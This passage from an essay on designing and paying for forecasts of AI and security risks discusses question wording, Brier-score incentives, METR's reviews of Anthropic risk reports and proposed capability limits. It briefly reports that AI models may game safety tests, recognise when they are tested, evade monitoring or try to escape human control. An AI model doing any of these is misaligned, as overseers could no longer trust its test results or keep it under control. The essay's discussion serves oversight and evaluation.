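2. Let someone without a stake write the questions. That person shouldn't work for the sponsor, or for the forecasters, who would prefer easy questions. Show the draft to the keenest supporter and the keenest opponent of the spending, and ask whether each would accept an unwelcome answer to it. The Office of Technology Assessment used advisory panels with opposing interests for much the same reason.

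3. Hire more than one team. Take the invented consultants from earlier, whose forecasts had a standard deviation of 4 points, with half the variance common to all of them. Averaging three forecasts cuts the standard deviation to about 3.3 points, and averaging ten cuts it only to 3.0. A few teams with different evidence are therefore worth more than many similar ones. Don't pick them for their views, as the organizers of Team B did, and settle beforehand how to combine their answers.

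4. Promise publication whatever the result. Announce the number of teams and the publication date at the start, so that outsiders will notice a missing report. If the sponsor comments on a draft, publish the text from before and after. METR (2026) did this in May when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low. It published an original and an updated review, with an appendix on the differences. In the updated version, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, it still thought that Anthropic had not adequately supported the claim.

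5. Require probabilities, dates and resolution rules. A resolution rule names the evidence that will settle a question and the person who will judge it. Nobody could grade a forecast of "a serious AI-assisted attack". If the spending might change the outcome, ask for the probability with it and without it.

6. Record dissent. Publish every forecaster's number, and let whoever disagrees most explain why. When METR assessed how fast Anthropic was improving its models, most of the team settled on about twice the earlier rate. As Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports, METR also told readers that the team was not unanimous, and that 1.3 times or three times would not have surprised it.

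7. Schedule a review. Set a date for grading the forecast, and name an event that would reopen the decision sooner.

### Why pay must depend on accuracy

These choices constrain the sponsor, but a consultant who hopes for more work still has a reason to please the sponsor. Suppose the consultant believes an event has probability q and reports p. Let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The sponsor pays A − B(p − o)², a fixed sum minus B times the Brier score. If the sponsor likes high numbers, the consultant also gains k × p from pleasing them, where k is the gain from reporting 100% instead of 0%.

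The event happens with probability q, so the consultant expects to earn

A − B[q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²] + kp

The part in square brackets equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The consultant can't affect q(1 − q), and so chooses p to make kp − B(p − q)² as large as possible. Raising p stops paying when k = 2B(p − q), which gives

p = q + k/(2B)

With k at $20,000, the reports come out like this:

| Consultant's real belief | Fixed fee (B = 0) | B = $50,000 | B = $500,000 |
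|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | As high as they dare | 25% | 7% |
| 20% | As high as they dare | 40% | 22% |

The 5% row matters because the minister should buy grid protection only above 10%. With the smaller penalty, the consultant's report would lead the minister to spend $100 million on protection that the consultant privately thinks is a waste.

A large B is expensive. If the consultant must never owe money, A has to be about as large as B, and a consultant who believes the probability is 20% would then earn about $420,000 on average. Reducing k is cheaper. If barring the consultant from later contracts on the same program lowers k to $2,000, a B of $50,000 limits the exaggeration to the same 2 points, and the average payment falls to about $42,000.

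The formula assumes that the consultant cares only about average earnings. A small firm that dislikes risk will report probabilities closer to 50% than it believes, because a 50% forecast earns the same whatever happens. Spreading the pay over several questions reduces this problem.

### Outcomes too distant or too terrible to grade

Paying for accuracy works less well when the outcome won't be known for years. A dollar due in ten years is worth 39 cents now to someone who discounts the future at 10% a year. If the consultant also thinks there is only a 50% chance that the sponsor will still be around to pay, a B of $500,000 has the same effect as one of about $96,000, and the exaggeration grows from 2 points to 10.

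Even prompt payment gives a consultant little incentive to report the probability of a rare event accurately. A consultant who believes an event has a 1% chance but reports 0.1% loses an average of $500,000 × 0.009² ≈ $40 for understating the probability by a factor of ten.

With a catastrophe, the consultant may not live to collect. Pay then matters only in the future where nothing happens, and the best report becomes

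p = k/(2B(1 − q))

With B at $500,000 and k at $20,000, someone who believes the chance is 1% reports 2.0% and someone who believes it is 20% reports 2.5%, so the sponsor learns almost nothing about what either of them believes.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A company's models may do well on its tests only because training taught them to game those tests.

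A commissioner can instead pay for forecasts of near-term indicators and have each team say beforehand how much each result would change its estimate of the distant danger. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. However, Anthropic collects these figures itself, and they can depend heavily on definitions, as its changing counts of AI-written code show.

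A sponsor can more easily check whether a promised safeguard is running. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 11 months, across 133 million contractor chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A sponsor could have asked an inspector every month whether the filters were on.

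Another approach is to pay two teams according to how accurately each predicts the other's median. As long as they can't coordinate, each team's best strategy is to work out what a careful team would conclude. But both teams can share a mistaken assumption, as the American agencies did about Soviet missiles, so a sponsor also needs an outside reviewer to examine their reasoning.

### METR's October 2026 review

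Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) estimates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend. The company rated that risk "low", up from "very low" in February. It set out its argument as numbered claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also listed ways it might be wrong, such as models recognizing tests more often than it believes.

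In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

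Two forecasters can agree today and disagree completely about the next model. In this invented example, the risk is the product of three probabilities:

| | Safeguards keep the risk low | Limited ability keeps the risk low |
|---|---|---|
| Model is misaligned | 2% | 20% |
| Model is able to cause a catastrophe | 50% | 0.5% |
| Safeguards fail | 5% | 50% |
| Risk today | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Risk once the chance of such ability is 50% | 0.05% | 5% |

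If two forecasters gave the same low estimate of risk, a board that asked only for a number might approve a more capable model because they agreed. It needs to ask what keeps the risk low and which new ability would raise it. The board can also use the answer to decide when to commission the next review.

METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described its review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages but did neither. METR changed some details after Anthropic's comments but none of its conclusions. Even an unused veto makes a favorable review less convincing, because readers can't know whether a harsh one would have been published. METR also depends on AI labs for access, so it probably has some incentive to favor them.

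The terms then improved. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, Anthropic announced on October 15 that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team, and it has no veto over publication of their risk analysis. But it can still remove confidential details. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had seen more than before and could state their main conclusions, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative.

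Brinsa describes why the missing evidence mattered. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was probably true, but it hid how close the estimate was to 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) separately concluded that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk but had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A sponsor can let a company hide its methods, but should never let it report only whether a number is above or below a threshold.

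### Limits that would trigger safeguards

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI labs agree on how to act on a measurement before they know its result (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Labs would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, and on other measurements. They would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Pachocki also published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5.

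A week later Altman and Brockman backed the idea. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. So the proposal includes a decision but sets no threshold and names nobody to judge the result.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's own loss curve and offered to collaborate, but saw three drawbacks in a limit on loss. It misses what models learn in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. Labs can shift the figure by changing how they train or test. And a limit would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese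 summary of the post, lists some of Kaplan's examples:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Had the labs set a limit at 0.89, it would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model.

Each lab would gain from a measure on which its rivals reach the limit first. Outsiders can't tell which lab would benefit from using loss as the measure, because each company calculates it with its own code and only the slopes are comparable. But both companies gave competitors useful information by publishing their curves, which is some evidence that they are sincere. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better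 than counting computing power alone.

Labs can also withdraw such promises. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's complaint that Anthropic's current safety policy drops the company's commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it can't show that the risk is acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility. That may be right for a company whose rivals keep going, but a limit that the company can revise under pressure is a weak basis for anyone else's plans.

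A government could now commission forecasts of when the leading models will reach a proposed limit and when adequate monitoring will be ready. If the forecast dates were 2027 and 2029, the government would have a reason to act before the labs agreed on anything. It should use several measures, because they are harder to game than one. Anthropic suggests general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

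### When officials ignore a good forecast

Even a well-made forecast may never reach the person who decides. A former senior adviser at the British Treasury, who now trains officials in forecasting, says that senior officials often don't know which risks to look at, so forecasters send them precise answers to questions they didn't ask. Some ministers can't read a graph, and their staff are likely to send back a paper containing a raw percentage as too technical. The adviser adds that the British government and American intelligence both closed their internal forecasting markets.

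This is one person's account, and a trainer benefits if people believe that training is what governments lack. But it fits the few documented cases in which a forecast visibly changed a decision.

The most convincing remedy is to agree on the action before the forecast arrives. In 2020 the United Nations and its partners had a plan for floods in Bangladesh that set the forecast level at which they would send help. When forecasts passed that level in July, the UN released about $5 million, and many households received cash before the water peaked. Because the plan was already agreed, nobody had to persuade a minister to act during the emergency. Economists who surveyed the area later found that recipients were 36% less likely to have gone a day without eating. AI forecasters lack the long records of river forecasters, however, so an official may reasonably want a higher threshold or a smaller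 first payment.

Officials may also trust a forecast more if they helped make it. In experiments, people were considerably more willing to rely on a statistical model when they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A sponsor can ask the minister and senior staff to write down their own probabilities before they see the teams' numbers. The former Treasury adviser thinks the most useful moment comes when two people in the same room find their estimates are 40 percentage points apart.

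The covering note should then start with the action: "The forecast is above the level at which you agreed to pay." None of this will persuade a minister who doesn't want to know, but once the threshold and the forecast are both public, the minister has to explain refusing to pay.

### A specimen commission

The ministry, sums and dates are invented.

| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Decision | The energy minister will decide by September 30, 2027 whether to spend $100 million on grid protection. |
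| Threshold | Pay if protection lowers the chance of a successful attack by more than 10 percentage points. The minister has signed this rule, and the national auditor holds a copy. |
| Main question | What is the chance that, from 2028 to the end of 2030, an AI-assisted attack cuts power to a million customers for 24 hours, (a) without the protection and (b) with it? |
| Near-term questions | By August 31, 2027: Will an AI model that anyone can download take over the cyber agency's test copy of a grid control room? Will the protection stop at least eight of ten test attacks? Will utilities report more than 20 break-ins to control systems between June and August? Each team states beforehand how each result would change its answers to the main question. |
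| Wording and judging | A government statistician with no role in the energy budget writes the questions. A supporter and an opponent of the spending approve them. The cyber agency judges the outcomes, and a retired judge settles disputes. |
| Teams | Three, working separately. None sells grid protection, and none may bid for related work for three years. |
| Pay | $100,000 per team, plus $50,000 × (1 − Brier score) for each near-term question. The auditor holds another $50,000 per team until 2031 and pays it by the same formula on (a) or (b), whichever matches what the minister did. The most the ministry can pay is $900,000. |
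| Combining | The minister uses the median of the three differences between (a) and (b). If the teams fall on both sides of 10 points, they first have two weeks to identify the assumption that divides them and revise. |
| Publication | All three reports appear on May 31, 2027, and any revisions appear beside the originals. The ministry may remove details that would help an attacker, but never a probability, and the teams may say where it did so. If the ministry misses the date, the teams publish. |
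| Dissent | Every forecaster's own numbers appear. Anyone more than 10 points from their team's answer may add a page. |
| Review | The auditor grades the near-term questions in September 2027, before the minister decides, and the main question in January 2031. The minister reconsiders in January 2029, or within 60 days if a downloadable model passes the control-room test after the decision. |
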